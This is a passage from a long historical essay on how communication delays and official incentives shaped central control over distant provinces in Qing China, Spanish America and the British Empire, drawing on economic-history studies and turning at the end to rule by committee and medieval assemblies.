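Their best evidence is a reform by the Yongzheng emperor (1723–35). He legalised some of the surcharges that magistrates had been collecting and used the money for local government and for a salary supplement called "honesty-nourishing silver". The reform worked at first, but under his successor, higher officials increasingly took the money for other purposes, especially when funds were short, and magistrates went back to unofficial fees. Some even resisted higher salaries, because hidden income was safer.

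Ma and Rubin also point to China's customs service, which foreigners ran in the late nineteenth century with fixed rules, good pay and secure jobs. It had little corruption, and revenue rose quickly. But customs houses in a limited number of ports are easier to watch than tax collectors in 1,500 counties, so the service doesn't show that secure pay would have worked everywhere.

Their comparison with Europe gives mixed evidence on whether absolute rule kept taxes low. In the late eighteenth century, annual tax per head was worth 1.3 days of an unskilled worker's wages in China, 12.6 in England and 22.8 in the Dutch Republic, and the latter two had constitutional limits on their rulers. But France, which Ma and Rubin class as absolutist, collected 11.4 days' wages, nearly as much as England. The shogun had no constitutional limits on his power either. Absolute power alone therefore can't explain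 why Qing taxes were so low, although it could have made the problem of size harder to solve.

### Secret letters to the emperor

Qing emperors sometimes worked hard to find out what their officials were doing. Ordinary reports went through offices in Beijing, where clerks copied them and secretaries drafted replies before the emperor read them. In the 1690s, the Kangxi emperor began letting a few trusted men write to him directly. One was Cao Yin, a servant of the imperial household who ran the silk works in Nanjing and sent the emperor news of harvests, rice prices and local officials. Kangxi wrote his answers on the letters in red ink and sent them back. Historians call these letters palace memorials, and Silas Wu's *Communication and Imperial Control in China* (1970) describes how the system developed.

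Yongzheng, Kangxi's son, increased the number of correspondents from roughly a hundred to more than a thousand and gave them locked boxes. He encouraged them to report on one another, so a governor could not know whether his subordinates were writing to the emperor about him. This was a parallel channel like the Roman procurator's, but with many more people.

The system took up much of the emperor's time. Yongzheng answered letters late into the night, often dozens in a day. Under his successors, the Grand Council, a small group of close advisers, handled more of the work and its clerks copied the letters, so secretaries again stood between the emperor and his informants. Most magistrates had no right to send palace memorials, so the emperor heard about the counties mainly from senior officials, who could be corrupt themselves. According to Sng, corruption scandals implicated 30 of the 139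 men who served Qianlong as governors or governors-general. Provincial officials in Gansu, in the north-west, conspired to report false droughts and claim relief money until investigators exposed them in 1781.

Pressure from the emperor could also produce false reports. In 1768, rumours spread that sorcerers were stealing people's souls by cutting off the ends of their braids. In *Soulstealers* (1990), the historian Philip Kuhn describes how the Qianlong emperor used his secret correspondence to scold governors for hiding the affair and to demand arrests. The governors arrested suspects and tortured them into confessing. When senior ministers questioned the prisoners again, they found that the confessions were not credible, and the emperor called off the hunt.

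### Thin government, long rule

Sng notes that China had one civil official for every 11,250 people in 1750, while England already had one royal official for every 4,000 in the sixteenth century. Yet the Qing dynasty lasted 267 years, about twice the median for the large states Taagepera studied and only a year less than the shogunate, which taxed much more effectively.

Several things may have helped the Qing survive. Low tax rates on a vast population still brought in far more than the shogun collected, enough to support about 800,000 soldiers. Officials rarely extorted money from the gentry, the families of men with official degrees, so the people best placed to lead a revolt had less reason to start one. Ambitious commoners could join the gentry by passing the state examinations. Successions were also orderly, with only six emperors between 1644 and 1850, each succeeded by a son.

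The peace became less secure as revenue fell. Uprisings grew more frequent from the 1770s, and the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, in which about 20 million people died, nearly destroyed the dynasty. The court survived by letting provincial governors make their own decisions and keep the taxes they raised, apart from a fixed annual payment to Beijing. Japan's shogun had always let lords govern most of the country, and a coalition of the strongest lords overthrew him in 1868. The Qing court never fully recovered the powers it had given its governors, but it lasted another 47 years after the rebellion ended.

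## Spanish America: closer supervision raised revenue and alienated local elites

The king of Spain ruled America from California to Patagonia, but his orders took months to arrive, whereas a Qing emperor could get an urgent message from Beijing to Shanghai within ten days. Spanish orders went from Madrid to Seville, crossed the Atlantic with a merchant fleet that took about three months to reach Veracruz, and then travelled inland to Mexico City. Orders for Lima usually took six to nine months, because they had to cross Panama by mule and continue on a second ship down the Pacific coast, against the wind and the current. The voyage home was slower, and at best one fleet a year sailed on each route, so a viceroy, the king's deputy in one of the empire's main divisions, could wait a year or two for an answer. Dispatch boats also sailed in the intervals between fleets, and from 1764 a mail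 ship left for Havana every month, but Spain had lost the mainland by the time the telegraph came.

Spain still held most of that mainland for about three centuries, more than twice the median duration for the large states in Taagepera's study, so long delays alone did not make its rule short.

### The king's desk

Philip II (reigned 1556–1598) preferred to do business in writing rather than in conversation, and insisted on reading, correcting and annotating documents himself. In *The Grand Strategy of Philip II* (1998), the historian Geoffrey Parker counts more than 1,250 petitions that reached him in March 1571, about forty a day, on top of letters from his generals and ambassadors. American business went first to the Council of the Indies in Madrid, which summarised each matter and recommended a decision, and the king wrote his answer in the margin. Papers piled up waiting for him. According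 to a well-known story, one of his viceroys joked that he would live for ever if death had to come from Spain, because decisions took so long to arrive.

Philip's government also collected more information than it used. In 1577 the Council sent officials in America a list of fifty questions about their districts, on subjects ranging from rivers to local languages. Replies came in over the next decade, many with maps by indigenous painters, but the royal cosmographer who had asked for them made little use of them.

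### "I obey but do not execute"

An order from Madrid might be mistaken from the start or out of date when it arrived. Castilian law had provided a procedure for such cases since the Middle Ages, and the Crown allowed it in America too. An official who thought an order unjust or based on false information could kiss the paper, hold it over his head as a sign of respect and declare *obedezco pero no cumplo*, "I obey but do not execute". He then suspended the order, wrote to the king to explain why, and waited for a reply. The formula let him acknowledge the king's authority while assuming that the king would have decided differently if he had known the facts.

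Officials in Mexico used this latitude after the New Laws of 1542, in which Charles V, Philip's father, tried to phase out the encomienda. An encomienda entitled a settler to tribute and labour from an indigenous community, and under the new laws it would return to the Crown when its holder died. Francisco Tello de Sandoval, the inspector who brought the laws to Mexico, found the settlers close to revolt. He suspended the most disputed articles and let the settlers appeal, and in 1545 Charles withdrew the rule on inheritance. In Peru the viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, insisted on enforcing the laws. The settlers rebelled, and he died fighting them in 1546.

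Tello de Sandoval had shown the king how strongly the settlers would resist, but he had also protected people who lived off the forced labour the king was trying to stop. From Spain it was hard to tell an honest warning from an excuse, and even an appeal that failed delayed the order. If the answer took eighteen months, an official on a five-year term had put off the order for nearly a third of his time in office.

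The historian John Leddy Phelan took a more favorable view in "Authority and Flexibility in the Spanish Imperial Bureaucracy" (1960). Officials in the colonies received so many conflicting instructions that they could not follow them all, and he argued that choosing among them gave people there a say without challenging the king's right to overrule them.

### Officials who bought their posts

Outside the larger cities, local officials called corregidores collected the head tax on indigenous people and judged cases. The Crown hardly raised their salaries in almost two centuries, and in the late seventeenth century it began selling the posts, usually for five years. *Bourbon Reforms and State Capacity in the Spanish Empire* (Chiovelli, Fergusson and colleagues, 2024) describes how buyers recovered their money. They taxed people who were exempt, such as women and the elderly, kept part of the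 proceeds, and forced villagers to buy goods at inflated prices (the *repartimiento*). In Peru in 1778, a mule that cost 11 pesos sold for 35.

One corregidor reported spending 127,000 pesos, including 16,000 for the post, 41,000 for goods to sell and 19,000 in interest. He reported receiving 4,000 pesos in salary and 99,000 from forced sales. On these figures he lost 24,000 pesos, so either he misjudged the investment or he had income he did not report.

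Creoles, the American-born descendants of Spanish settlers, also profited. They lent corregidores the money to buy their posts and supplied the goods, and villagers who needed cash to pay for those goods went to work in Creole mines, mills and farms. By one estimate, the repartimiento mobilised almost half of Peru's indigenous workforce in 1754, while the official labour draft for the mines took 6%. Victims had little recourse because the corregidor was also the local judge. The Crown reviewed its officials when their terms ended, but the reviews achieved little. Creoles had also bought seats on the high courts that were supposed to supervise the countryside.

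Selling posts raised money for the Crown immediately but reduced its control over who governed. In "Office-Selling, Corruption, and Long-Term Development in Peru" (2018), the political scientist Jenny Guardado used the prices of governorships to identify where buyers expected to extract the most. European wars affected how selective the Crown could be about buyers, which helped her separate the effect of bad governors from other features of a province. Governorships of provinces with more to extract sold for more and attracted worse buyers, and those provinces today have lower household consumption, less schooling and fewer public services. Her evidence comes from Peru, so the damage may have been different elsewhere.

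### A new layer of governors

Britain's capture of Havana in 1762 persuaded Charles III that he needed more money and better defences. He sent José de Gálvez to inspect New Spain, the viceroyalty centred on Mexico. In 1768 Gálvez reported that the Crown was receiving only half the tribute it was owed. He proposed replacing the "greedy incapable tyrants" in the provinces with intendants, a kind of provincial governor France had used since the sixteenth century.

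Gálvez became the minister responsible for America in 1776 and began installing intendants in 1782. The Crown chose them carefully, preferred men born in Spain and set no limit on how long they served. It paid them 6,000 pesos a year, while the average corregidor earned 1,380. Each intendant controlled justice, finance and war in his province under the viceroy, but could also write directly to ministers in Spain. The Crown banned the repartimiento and replaced the corregidores with subdelegates, who worked under the intendant and received 3–5% of the tax they collected.

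Adding a layer of officials tightened the king's control, even though each hand-off can lose part of a ruler's intention, because the existing layers were too far apart to supervise anyone. The average royal treasury was almost 900 kilometres from the viceroy's capital and 500 from the nearest high court, but only 200 from the new intendant. Each intendant took over an area that seven to ten corregidores had governed, according to slides by Chiovelli and colleagues, so he had few enough subordinates to supervise them all.

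### Thirty-four per cent more revenue

The first intendants took up their posts in Río de la Plata, around modern Argentina, in 1783. Others followed in Peru in 1784 and in Mexico and Chile in 1787. Then Gálvez died, and the Crown never introduced intendants in what is now Colombia, although the rules for them were already drafted. Small accidents also caused delays. The British captured the new intendant of Yucatán at sea and held him for months, and other appointees had to wait for printed copies of their instructions.

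Chiovelli and colleagues used this uneven timing to estimate what the intendants achieved, with accounts from 85 treasuries for 1770–1800. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in revenue where an intendant had arrived with the change over the same years where none had. In its simplest form their equation is

ln *R* = *a* + *d* + *βI*

Here *R* is a treasury's revenue in a given year, *a* is that treasury's usual level, and *d* covers whatever affected all treasuries that year, such as war or inflation. *I* is 0 before the intendant arrives and 1 afterwards. The estimated *β* is 0.29, which means revenue was about 34% higher than it would have been without an intendant (e^0.29 = 1.34). If revenue had risen by 12% in places without an intendant, for instance, it would have risen by 50% in places with one (1.12 × 1.34 = 1.50).

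The method works only if revenue in the two groups of treasuries would have followed the same path without the reform. It did follow the same path before the intendants arrived, and the timing of their arrival was mostly unrelated to geography, population or earlier revenue. Revenue rose only once the intendant was there in person, not when the reform was announced. The size of the gain is less certain, because it varies with the comparison used.

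| Comparison | Estimated gain in revenue |
|---|---|
| All treasuries, main method | 34% |
| All treasuries, a method that allows the effect to vary between places | 39% |
| Reformed treasuries against Colombia only | 28% |
| Reformed treasuries only, early against late | 26% |
| Colombia against a weighted mix of reformed treasuries that matched it before 1783 | 13% |

The revenue gain was largest in middling towns that the Crown had neglected, such as Huamanga and Trujillo in Peru and Salta in Argentina. It was small in ports, mining centres and the viceroys' capitals, where the state was already strong. Revenue rose roughly 50% at treasuries in the half nearest to an intendant's capital, but showed no statistically significant rise in the farther half. Intendants were supposed to tour their provinces every year, but the provinces were huge and the roads poor, so distance still made it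 easier for subdelegates to cheat.

Intendants born outside America raised more revenue than those born there, and those under fifty raised more than older men. Newcomers to colonial government also did somewhat better. Chiovelli and colleagues take this as evidence that outsiders were less beholden to local families. Intendants also raised more the longer they served, which may mean that they learned the job or that the Crown kept the better ones. The intendant of Cuzco wrote to Gálvez in 1785 that people there "laugh at the orders of the king."

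The Crown also learned more about its territory. Intendants had to send in maps and reports, and the share of land for which the royal archive held a map rose by 1.1 percentage points, or about 12% of the average share.

### Fewer revolts and fewer namesakes

Indigenous communities had the most to gain from the end of the corregidores. Chiovelli and colleagues recorded 352 indigenous rebellions between 1770 and 1799 and estimated that intendants reduced the number by 0.29 per province per year. The reduction can exceed the average for the whole period, about 0.25, because rebellions were much more common just before the reform. In 1780, Túpac Amaru led a huge uprising in Peru to abolish the corregidores and their forced sales.

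That uprising also makes the estimate harder to trust, since violence would probably have subsided after its defeat even without intendants. Harsher repression could also have reduced violence. The explorer Alexander von Humboldt, who travelled in Mexico in 1803–04, did report that intendants had improved the lives of indigenous farmers, although they never fully ended the forced sales.

Creoles lost the profits from those sales and paid more in *donativos*, supposedly voluntary contributions to Spain's wars. Most of the extra revenue went to soldiers, officials and payments to Spain. Roads, hospitals, schools and similar services received about 3% of spending, and the reform did not increase that share.

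Chiovelli and colleagues used baptism records to gauge what Creoles thought of the Crown. Among some 350,000 boys, the share with the same first name as the serving viceroy fell by 10.8 percentage points after an intendant arrived. The share hardly changed among boys with indigenous surnames, who made up only about 5% of the names in the records.

This measure is ingenious but fragile, because a viceroy with a common name has many namesakes whatever parents think of him. Juan José de Vértiz was viceroy of Río de la Plata when the first intendants arrived in 1783, and Nicolás del Campo replaced him the next year. More boys would have been called Juan than Nicolás under any system of government. The result holds when Antonio and Manuel, the two most common names among viceroys, are left out, and when boys named after the king are also counted, but neither check fully removes the problem.

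### The reform or Napoleon

In 1808 Napoleon occupied Spain, forced Charles IV and his son Ferdinand to give up the throne and gave it to his own brother. Spanish Americans had to decide whom to obey, and within two years Creoles in several cities had set up their own governments. By 1825 Spain had lost the whole mainland. The reform might have hastened the loss by turning Creoles against the Crown, or Spain might have lost the mainland only because the Crown had collapsed at home.

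Chiovelli and colleagues looked for a link between revenue growth and revolt in 1,280 letters about events in America between 1807 and 1811. In provinces where revenue had grown by more than the median under the intendants, the share of letters about revolt was 18 percentage points higher; the average share was about 11%. But this compares only 27 provinces at one point in time, and economic growth might have both raised tax revenue and made people want freer trade. The 2024 draft calls the link "only suggestive". The later version, *Bourbon Reforms, State Capacity, and Revolution in the Spanish Empire* (2025), adds evidence from the biographies of notable people and concludes more firmly that the reform strengthened the independence movement.

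Colombia fits that conclusion poorly, and the comparison of letters leaves it out. It never had intendants, yet Bogotá and Cartagena were among the first cities to throw out their Spanish governors, in 1810. Peru had had intendants since 1784 and remained the main royalist stronghold until the 1820s. Intendants were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an early revolt. But the wider Bourbon reforms also reached Colombia, where higher taxes set off a large revolt in 1781.

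The timing also counts against the reform as the main cause. Creoles lived under intendants for more than twenty years without a general revolt. *State-Civil Society Cooperation and Conflict in the Spanish Empire* (Paquette 2007) shows that merchants and landowners in Buenos Aires, Santiago and Havana worked closely with the Crown until the late 1790s, through new merchant guilds and societies for economic improvement. They wanted privileges and gradual reform, and relations worsened mainly when war cut off Atlantic trade. The guilds depended on royal favour, so their minutes were unlikely to record disloyal views. The Crown was also courting these cities at the expense of Lima and Mexico City, where Creoles had more to lose. Even so, Paquette's evidence makes it hard to argue that the intendants had made a break inevitable by 1790.

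The reform may have weakened the Crown mainly by leaving it with fewer defenders in a crisis, rather than by provoking revolt. Garfias and Sellars argue in *When State Building Backfires* that central governments rely on local elites to put down unrest, and that taking power away from those elites makes them less willing to do so, which makes popular revolts more likely to start and spread, especially when the centre is weak. An earlier version of the paper tests this on Mexico, using records of rebellion, drought and the centralisation of tax collection from the late seventeenth century to the War of Independence. If the argument is right, the reform could have made local elites less willing to defend the Crown without any visible sign of disloyalty before 1808.

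Some of the Crown's officials doubted that tighter control would save the empire. Victorián de Villava, a judge from Spain on a high court in what is now Bolivia, wrote in 1797 that because of its size, distance and wealth, America "is not naturally governed from Europe". Paquette recounts that Villava proposed abolishing the viceroyalties and giving Creole-dominated courts more power, hoping this would at least delay a break with Spain.

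Spain's American possessions supplied a quarter of the Crown's ordinary income in 1790 and half in 1808–11, according to figures that Paquette quotes, so the Crown's ability to extract money was still growing when its rule began to break down. That growing ability did not make Spanish rule last, although it was probably not the only reason that rule ended. In Mexico, many wealthy Creoles at first helped the Crown fight the popular uprising that the priest Miguel Hidalgo began in 1810, and Spain kept control for another decade. Spain lost Mexico in 1821, after a revolution in Spain had brought liberals to power and Agustín de Iturbide, a Creole officer who had spent years fighting the rebels, changed sides.

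## The British Empire before and after the telegraph

Until the 1830s, messages between Britain and India took about as long as those between Spain and its American colonies had, but by 1870 a message from London could reach Bombay in hours. The British Empire is therefore the closest historical test of how a sharp drop in communication delays affects central rule.

Sailing ships carried letters to India around Africa. Headrick (2010), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, puts the voyage at four to six months each way, with further months in port waiting for the right winds, so a reply could take two years. Steamships removed much of this delay before the telegraph reached India. *The Social Shaping of British Communications Networks* (Hamill, 2010) reports that by the 1850s a letter took 30 to 45 days. It went across France by train, to Egypt by steamer, to Suez by camel and on to India by a second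 steamer.

News of the Indian rebellion of 1857 still took forty days to reach London, and the alarmed government backed a cable through the Red Sea. It cost £800,000 and never carried a message from end to end. The crews had stretched it too tightly over rocks, and worms ate into it. In 1861 an official inquiry found that only 3,000 of the 11,000 miles of undersea cable laid by then still worked.

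A telegraph line through the Ottoman Empire reached India by 1865. Operators had to resend each message 12 to 14 times along the route, and few of them knew English, so telegrams arrived late, garbled and out of order. A twenty-word telegram cost £2 17s by Headrick's account and £5 1s by Hamill's, when a family could live on £1 a week. In 1870, a cable from Suez to Bombay finally gave Britain a fast connection that it controlled. Another cable linked Japan to the network in 1871 (Nicholls 2009, *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century*).

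| Route for a message | London to India, one way | London to Japan, one way |
|---|---|---|
| Sailing ship, before the 1830s | 4–8 months | No British envoy |
| Steamship and overland, 1850s and 1860s | 30–45 days | 2–3 months |
| First telegraph lines, 1865 | 6 days through Turkey, 17 through Russia | No line |
| Cables of 1870–71 | About 6 hours | Hours |

### The man on the spot

Japan was never a British colony, but British envoys there, like colonial governors, could not get answers from London in time. Rutherford Alcock, who arrived in 1859 as the first British minister to Japan, found that his American counterpart outranked him. He promoted himself so that he could negotiate directly with the shogun's ministers, then wrote home to explain. The Foreign Secretary, Lord Russell, confirmed the promotion.

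Russell wanted Alcock to expand trade without starting a war. In 1863 the lord of Choshu, who wanted foreigners out of Japan, closed the Shimonoseki Strait to their ships. After a year Alcock organised a fleet from several Western countries to reopen it. Russell heard of the plan in August 1864, ordered Alcock home to explain himself and then wrote again to warn against using force. Neither letter could arrive before the fleet destroyed Choshu's guns in early September.

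Alcock's report of the victory reached London on 27 November, and Russell now approved of what he had done. But Alcock had already received the order to return, and he sailed before the approval arrived. He argued in his defence that ministers 14,000 miles away could not be blamed for misjudging events, but that he would have been at fault for following instructions written without knowledge of those events. Spanish officials who declared "I obey but do not execute" had reasoned in much the same way, but they waited for the king's answer, whereas Alcock fought a battle without waiting for London's approval.

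His successor, Harry Parkes, had a telegraph. In July 1875 Parkes feared that Russia and Japan were about to divide Korea between them, and he cabled a proposal to occupy Port Hamilton, a Korean island harbour, within days. The Foreign Office cabled its ministers in Berlin and St Petersburg, who had heard no rumours of such a plan, and told Parkes to drop the idea. Nicholls thinks Parkes would probably have gone ahead if he had been out of reach, since he had helped to bring about the Second Opium War as a young consul in China, but that is a guess about his character. The telegraph clearly gave London time to refuse, and it let ministers quickly check one official's story with others, which Nero had needed to send a man to Britain to do.

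### Instructions from London

The telegraph was useful to the British within India before they had a line to London. Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general, boasted in 1854 that Calcutta and Bombay could exchange messages in less than a day, when the post had taken a month. When the rebellion began in May 1857, signallers in Delhi sent a warning as the rebels took the city, and British officers in Lahore disarmed their Indian regiments two days later. One official later said that the telegraph had "saved India". This was an exaggeration, since Headrick thinks the rebellion failed largely because it did not spread beyond the northern plains. The governor-general and his commanders, who were in India themselves, gained the most control from the network, while ministers in London were still reading news that was forty days old.

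Once the long-distance telegraph lines worked, London could intervene in details. During the Crimean War of 1853–56, the British and French governments had already used short cables and land lines to interfere in military operations. By 1870 the Foreign Office had its own telegraph lines, and some officials had wires to their homes. Ernest Satow, the British minister in Tokyo from 1895 to 1900, later wrote in a handbook for diplomats that envoys had once interpreted their instructions freely but could now ask for new ones. When Britain negotiated an alliance with Japan in 1901–02, the Cabinet and the Foreign Office decided the terms, and Satow's successor, Claude MacDonald, mostly delivered drafts.

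A determined official could still disobey. In 1878 London told Lord Lytton, the viceroy of India, to hold back a mission to Afghanistan until Russia had answered a British protest. Lytton sent it anyway. The Afghans turned it back at the border, and Britain went to war with them that autumn.

### What London still had to take on trust

The British legation in Tokyo did most of its business by letter for years after the cable arrived. Telegrams to London cost 11 francs a word in 1875, and the Treasury told diplomats to be brief. Some telegrams were too brief to understand, and the codes that protected them from spies made errors more likely.

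Ministers also knew little about Japan and had other concerns. When a parliamentary committee questioned Parkes in 1872, its members asked basic questions. Satow asked for guidance soon after he arrived and received little beyond advice to concentrate on trade. He wrote mostly about politics instead, and nobody seems to have minded. He sent 78 semi-official letters to Lord Salisbury, who was both Prime Minister and Foreign Secretary, and Salisbury's secretary had to assure him that they were welcome even though Salisbury did not answer them. Nicholls estimates that London took real control of policy towards Japan only about 1901, thirty years after the cable made it possible, because Japan had not mattered enough before then. Until that point, London's limited capacity to process information had restricted its control more than delay had.

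Colonial governors also kept their control over information. A 1938 book on the Colonial Office still described the minister as relying mainly on the governor for facts, and said no minister would lightly overrule the governor.

A governor who wanted a war could exploit slow communication with London. In 1878 Bartle Frere, governor of the Cape Colony, was preparing to attack the Zulu kingdom, although ministers did not want a war. South Africa had no telegraph cable to Britain until the end of 1879. Michael Hicks Beach, the minister responsible, complained to the Prime Minister that he could not really control Frere without a telegraph and was not sure he could with one. According to Hill's unfinished working paper, *The Agency Problem of Empire*, Frere and a colleague, Theophilus Shepstone, falsified their reports to make the Zulu king look like a threat. The war that followed cost Britain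 £4.9 million. A cable would have let ministers object sooner, but Hill points out that faster messages do not by themselves expose a false report.

Hill also tested whether London kept governors honest by paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would fear dismissal. Leaving out interest, a dismissed governor loses

*F* = *B* × (*n* − *x*)

where *B* is the extra pay each year, *n* is the number of years he would have served if he had behaved, and *x* is the time he stays in office after misbehaving. A cable shortens *x*, so London could pay a smaller *B* for the same deterrent. Hill compared salaries in each colony before and after it got a cable and found an average fall of only £34 a year, which was not statistically significant. He concluded that London was not using high pay in this way.

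Hill's data cannot settle the question, because the expected fall in extra pay is small. A governor with £1,000 a year of extra pay and ten years left to serve would lose £9,000 if London took a year to discover his misconduct and remove him. If a cable cut that year to a month, he would stand to lose about the same amount with extra pay of £908 a year, a saving of £92 a year. Hill's margin of error runs from a fall of about £93 to a rise of about £25, so it just includes a saving of that size.

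He thinks London relied instead on settlers to watch their governors. From 1848 it gave elected assemblies control of domestic policy in colonies with many European settlers, beginning with Nova Scotia and the rest of Canada. London kept doing this after the cables arrived, in Western Australia in 1890 and Natal in 1893. Settlers had also demanded self-government, sometimes by rebelling, so supervising governors was probably not the only reason. The arrangement also had a drawback for London, as governors began to take the settlers' side, arguing for cheap British loans and against making colonists pay for their own defence. Still, the timing shows that faster messages did not always lead London to centralise.

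### Governors with friends in London

Some governors had little to fear from better information, because they had connections to the minister who received it. Xu (2018), in *The Costs of Patronage*, studied the careers of colonial governors and the finances of their colonies from 1854 to 1966. The colonial secretary appointed governors as he pleased until a 1930 reform put appointments under an independent board.

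An earlier version of the paper, Xu (2017), covers 456 governors in 70 colonies, leaving out India, which a different ministry ran. It counts a governor as connected to the colonial secretary if the two men shared a close enough ancestor, both held hereditary titles, both went to Eton, or both went to Oxford or Cambridge. Colonial secretaries served about three years on average, so a governor could gain or lose a connection without doing anything himself. This let Xu compare the same governor's record in connected and unconnected years.

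*The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu's summary of the study in Microeconomic Insights, reports that before 1930, governors earned 10% more when they were connected. Salaries depended on the post, so they earned more by getting better-paid colonies, which were also larger, healthier and closer to London. A governor raised 4% less revenue a year in the same colony when he was connected than when he was not. Connected governors granted more tax exemptions to wealthy settlers, which reduced customs revenue, and invested less in public works. The pay and revenue gaps both disappeared after the reform.

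Xu's loose measure of connection includes some very distant relatives and men who may never have met, which would normally make a real effect look smaller. He did not test the telegraph, and his figures for the patronage period combine years before and after the cables, so fast messages may have reduced favouritism somewhat. But they did not end it, since the gaps closed decades after the main cables were in place, when London changed how it chose governors. A minister who favoured his friends had little reason to act on reports that they were doing badly.

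How officials were selected seems to have mattered at lower ranks too. Robertson (2026) found that in British India between 1846 and 1885, district officers who had passed competitive exams were 80% more likely to receive high ratings than those appointed through patronage. The superiors who rated them may have been biased in their favour, but the districts they ran were also up to a third less likely to suffer a famine.

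### News for nationalists

Persian and Roman rulers had reserved their courier services for official use. Britain could not afford to do the same with its cables, so it opened them to paying customers, including news agencies and newspapers. It also built a cheap public post and telegraph in India, which had 700 post offices in 1854 and almost 13,000 in 1900.

Headrick argues that these networks helped to undermine British rule. In 1857 most Indians identified with a region, religion or caste rather than with India as a whole. By 1904, when the viceroy, Lord Curzon, announced that he would divide Bengal in two, newspapers and telegrams could spread the protest across the country. Protesters called for a boycott of British goods, and the government's recent cut in the price of press telegrams helped them.

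In 1905 Indian readers learned that Japan had defeated Russia, first on land at Mukden and then at sea in the Tsushima Strait. Britain was Japan's ally and welcomed the news. Many educated Indians saw the victories as proof that an Asian nation could beat a European one, and Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, remembered waiting eagerly for the papers each day. A steamer would have brought the news within weeks, so the speed of the ocean cables probably mattered less than the cheap newspapers, post and telegrams that spread it within India.

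The colonial government in India tried to censor the communications it could not monopolise. In 1878 it passed a law against seditious papers in Indian languages, and some papers responded by switching to English. It passed stricter laws in 1908 and 1910, and had fined about 300 newspapers under them by 1919. But it had too few staff to read everything that Indians printed, and many of them sympathised with the nationalists. The Indian National Congress, the main independence movement, used letters and telegrams to coordinate its regional offices. During the Second World War its supporters cut the government's telegraph wires and distributed leaflets by courier.

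### Why the empire's end is not a clean test

India became independent in 1947, 77 years after the direct cable opened. The telegraph's part in this is hard to separate from that of railways, cheap post and a large press, which arrived in the same decades. Headrick credits all of them together, and also mentions the English language and the shared experience of racial discrimination. He has no similar colony without a telegraph to compare India with.

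Two world wars also intervened. Many Indians supported Britain in the first and expected more self-government in return. Instead, the government made wartime censorship permanent, and in 1919 troops in Amritsar fired on an unarmed crowd and killed hundreds. The second war left Britain deep in debt. France and the Netherlands also lost most of their colonies within the next two decades, which suggests that much of the cause of the British Empire's collapse lay outside Britain's methods of rule.

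The British Empire kept growing after the telegraph. By Taagepera's measurements, it reached its greatest size in about 1925, more than fifty years after messages from London could first reach Bombay within hours. Slow messages had not protected British rule earlier, since Britain lost its thirteen American colonies in 1783, when orders still crossed the Atlantic by sail.

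## Rule by committee: co-emperors, assemblies and the Politburo

Spain and Britain tried to govern distant provinces from one capital. A state can instead have several rulers, so that decisions are made closer to events. Together they can read more reports than one ruler could, live in different parts of the country and stop each other from making mistakes. But they have to spend time conferring, and they may disagree, block each other's decisions or fight wars against each other.

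A committee can handle more business than one ruler only if its members divide the work. Ten members who each settle a tenth of the business can get through up to ten times as much as one ruler. If all ten have to settle everything together, they get through no more than one ruler would, and less when discussion takes time. Dividing the work is also dangerous, because each member sees little of what the others are doing and can build his own following. Faster communication reduces the time it takes to confer, but it doesn't align the members' interests or make them keep their promises to each other.

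### Four emperors on four frontiers

Between 235 and 284, Roman armies proclaimed more than twenty emperors, most of whom died violently. An emperor could be on only one frontier at a time. If the Persians attacked while he was on the Rhine, another general had to fight them, and if that general won, his soldiers might proclaim him emperor.

Diocletian took power in 284 and made Maximian, a fellow officer, his co-emperor in 286. In 293 the two senior emperors, called Augusti, each took a junior partner, called a Caesar. Historians call this arrangement the Tetrarchy, or rule of four. The four men travelled constantly and rarely went to Rome.

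| Emperor | Rank | Usual bases | Main campaigns, about 296–298 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diocletian | Augustus | Nicomedia, in north-west Turkey | Put down a revolt in Egypt |
| Maximian | Augustus | Milan | Guarded the Rhine, then fought in north Africa |
| Constantius | Caesar | Trier, near the Rhine | Recovered Britain from a usurper |
| Galerius | Caesar | Antioch, later Thessalonica | Fought and defeated Persia |

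A single emperor would have had to leave most of these campaigns to generals who might then have turned on him. But four courts were expensive. The Christian writer Lactantius, who hated Diocletian, was exaggerating when he complained that each of the four wanted as large an army as earlier emperors had kept for the whole empire, and that more people now lived off taxes than paid them. The four also didn't all carry out the same policy. When Diocletian ordered the persecution of Christians in 303, Constantius seems to have pulled down some churches and done little more.

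The partners' loyalty to each other had little to do with how fast they could exchange letters. Maximian owed his position to Diocletian, and the Caesars had married into the families of the Augusti and expected to succeed them. On 1 May 305 both Augusti abdicated and the Caesars took their places, as planned. But the new Caesars were Severus and Maximinus Daia, rather than Constantius's adult son Constantine and Maximian's adult son Maxentius.

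Constantius died at York the next year, and his soldiers proclaimed Constantine emperor. Maxentius then seized Rome, and his father, Maximian, came out of retirement to help him. Severus marched against them with troops who had once served under Maximian, and many changed sides. In 308 Diocletian, Maximian and Galerius met at Carnuntum on the Danube to agree on a new set of emperors, but the men they had demoted or left out kept their armies and ignored the decision. Constantine defeated his last rival in 324 and ruled alone.

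The rivals understood each other's claims well enough, and the meeting at Carnuntum shows that they could confer when they wanted to. But once Diocletian had retired, no one could make an army respect the agreed order of succession. Although he had solved the problem of distance for about twenty years, he had also given each possible successor an army.

### Why large countries had weaker assemblies

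Medieval kings shared power with assemblies of clergy, nobles and townsmen mainly because they needed money. Taxpayers feared that one grant would lead to demands for more. *The Legacy of Representation in Medieval Europe for Incomes and Institutions Today* (Bologna Pavlik and Young, 2017) describes the assembly as a way for a king to publicly give up some authority so that people would believe his promises and pay.

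Stasavage (2010), in *When Distance Mattered*, argued that many kingdoms had no active assembly because travel was too slow and expensive. An assembly could help a king raise money because people would lend to him more readily if they could check how he spent it, but checking required frequent meetings. Stasavage told Novak and Slauter (2012), in *Small States, Big Credit?*, that an assembly meeting once every three years could not monitor and change spending decisions. Refusing a new tax, however, takes only one meeting. He therefore expected assemblies in larger countries to meet less often and have less power over spending, but to be just as likely as those in smaller countries to have a veto on taxes.

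To test this, he collected data on 30 European states and cities from the thirteenth century to the eighteenth, in blocks of fifty years. For each block he recorded whether an assembly existed, how often it met, whether new taxes needed its consent and whether it had a say in spending. He analysed the 24 states for which he also had the other data he needed. One of his measures of geographic scale was the average straight-line distance a representative would have had to travel to a meeting.

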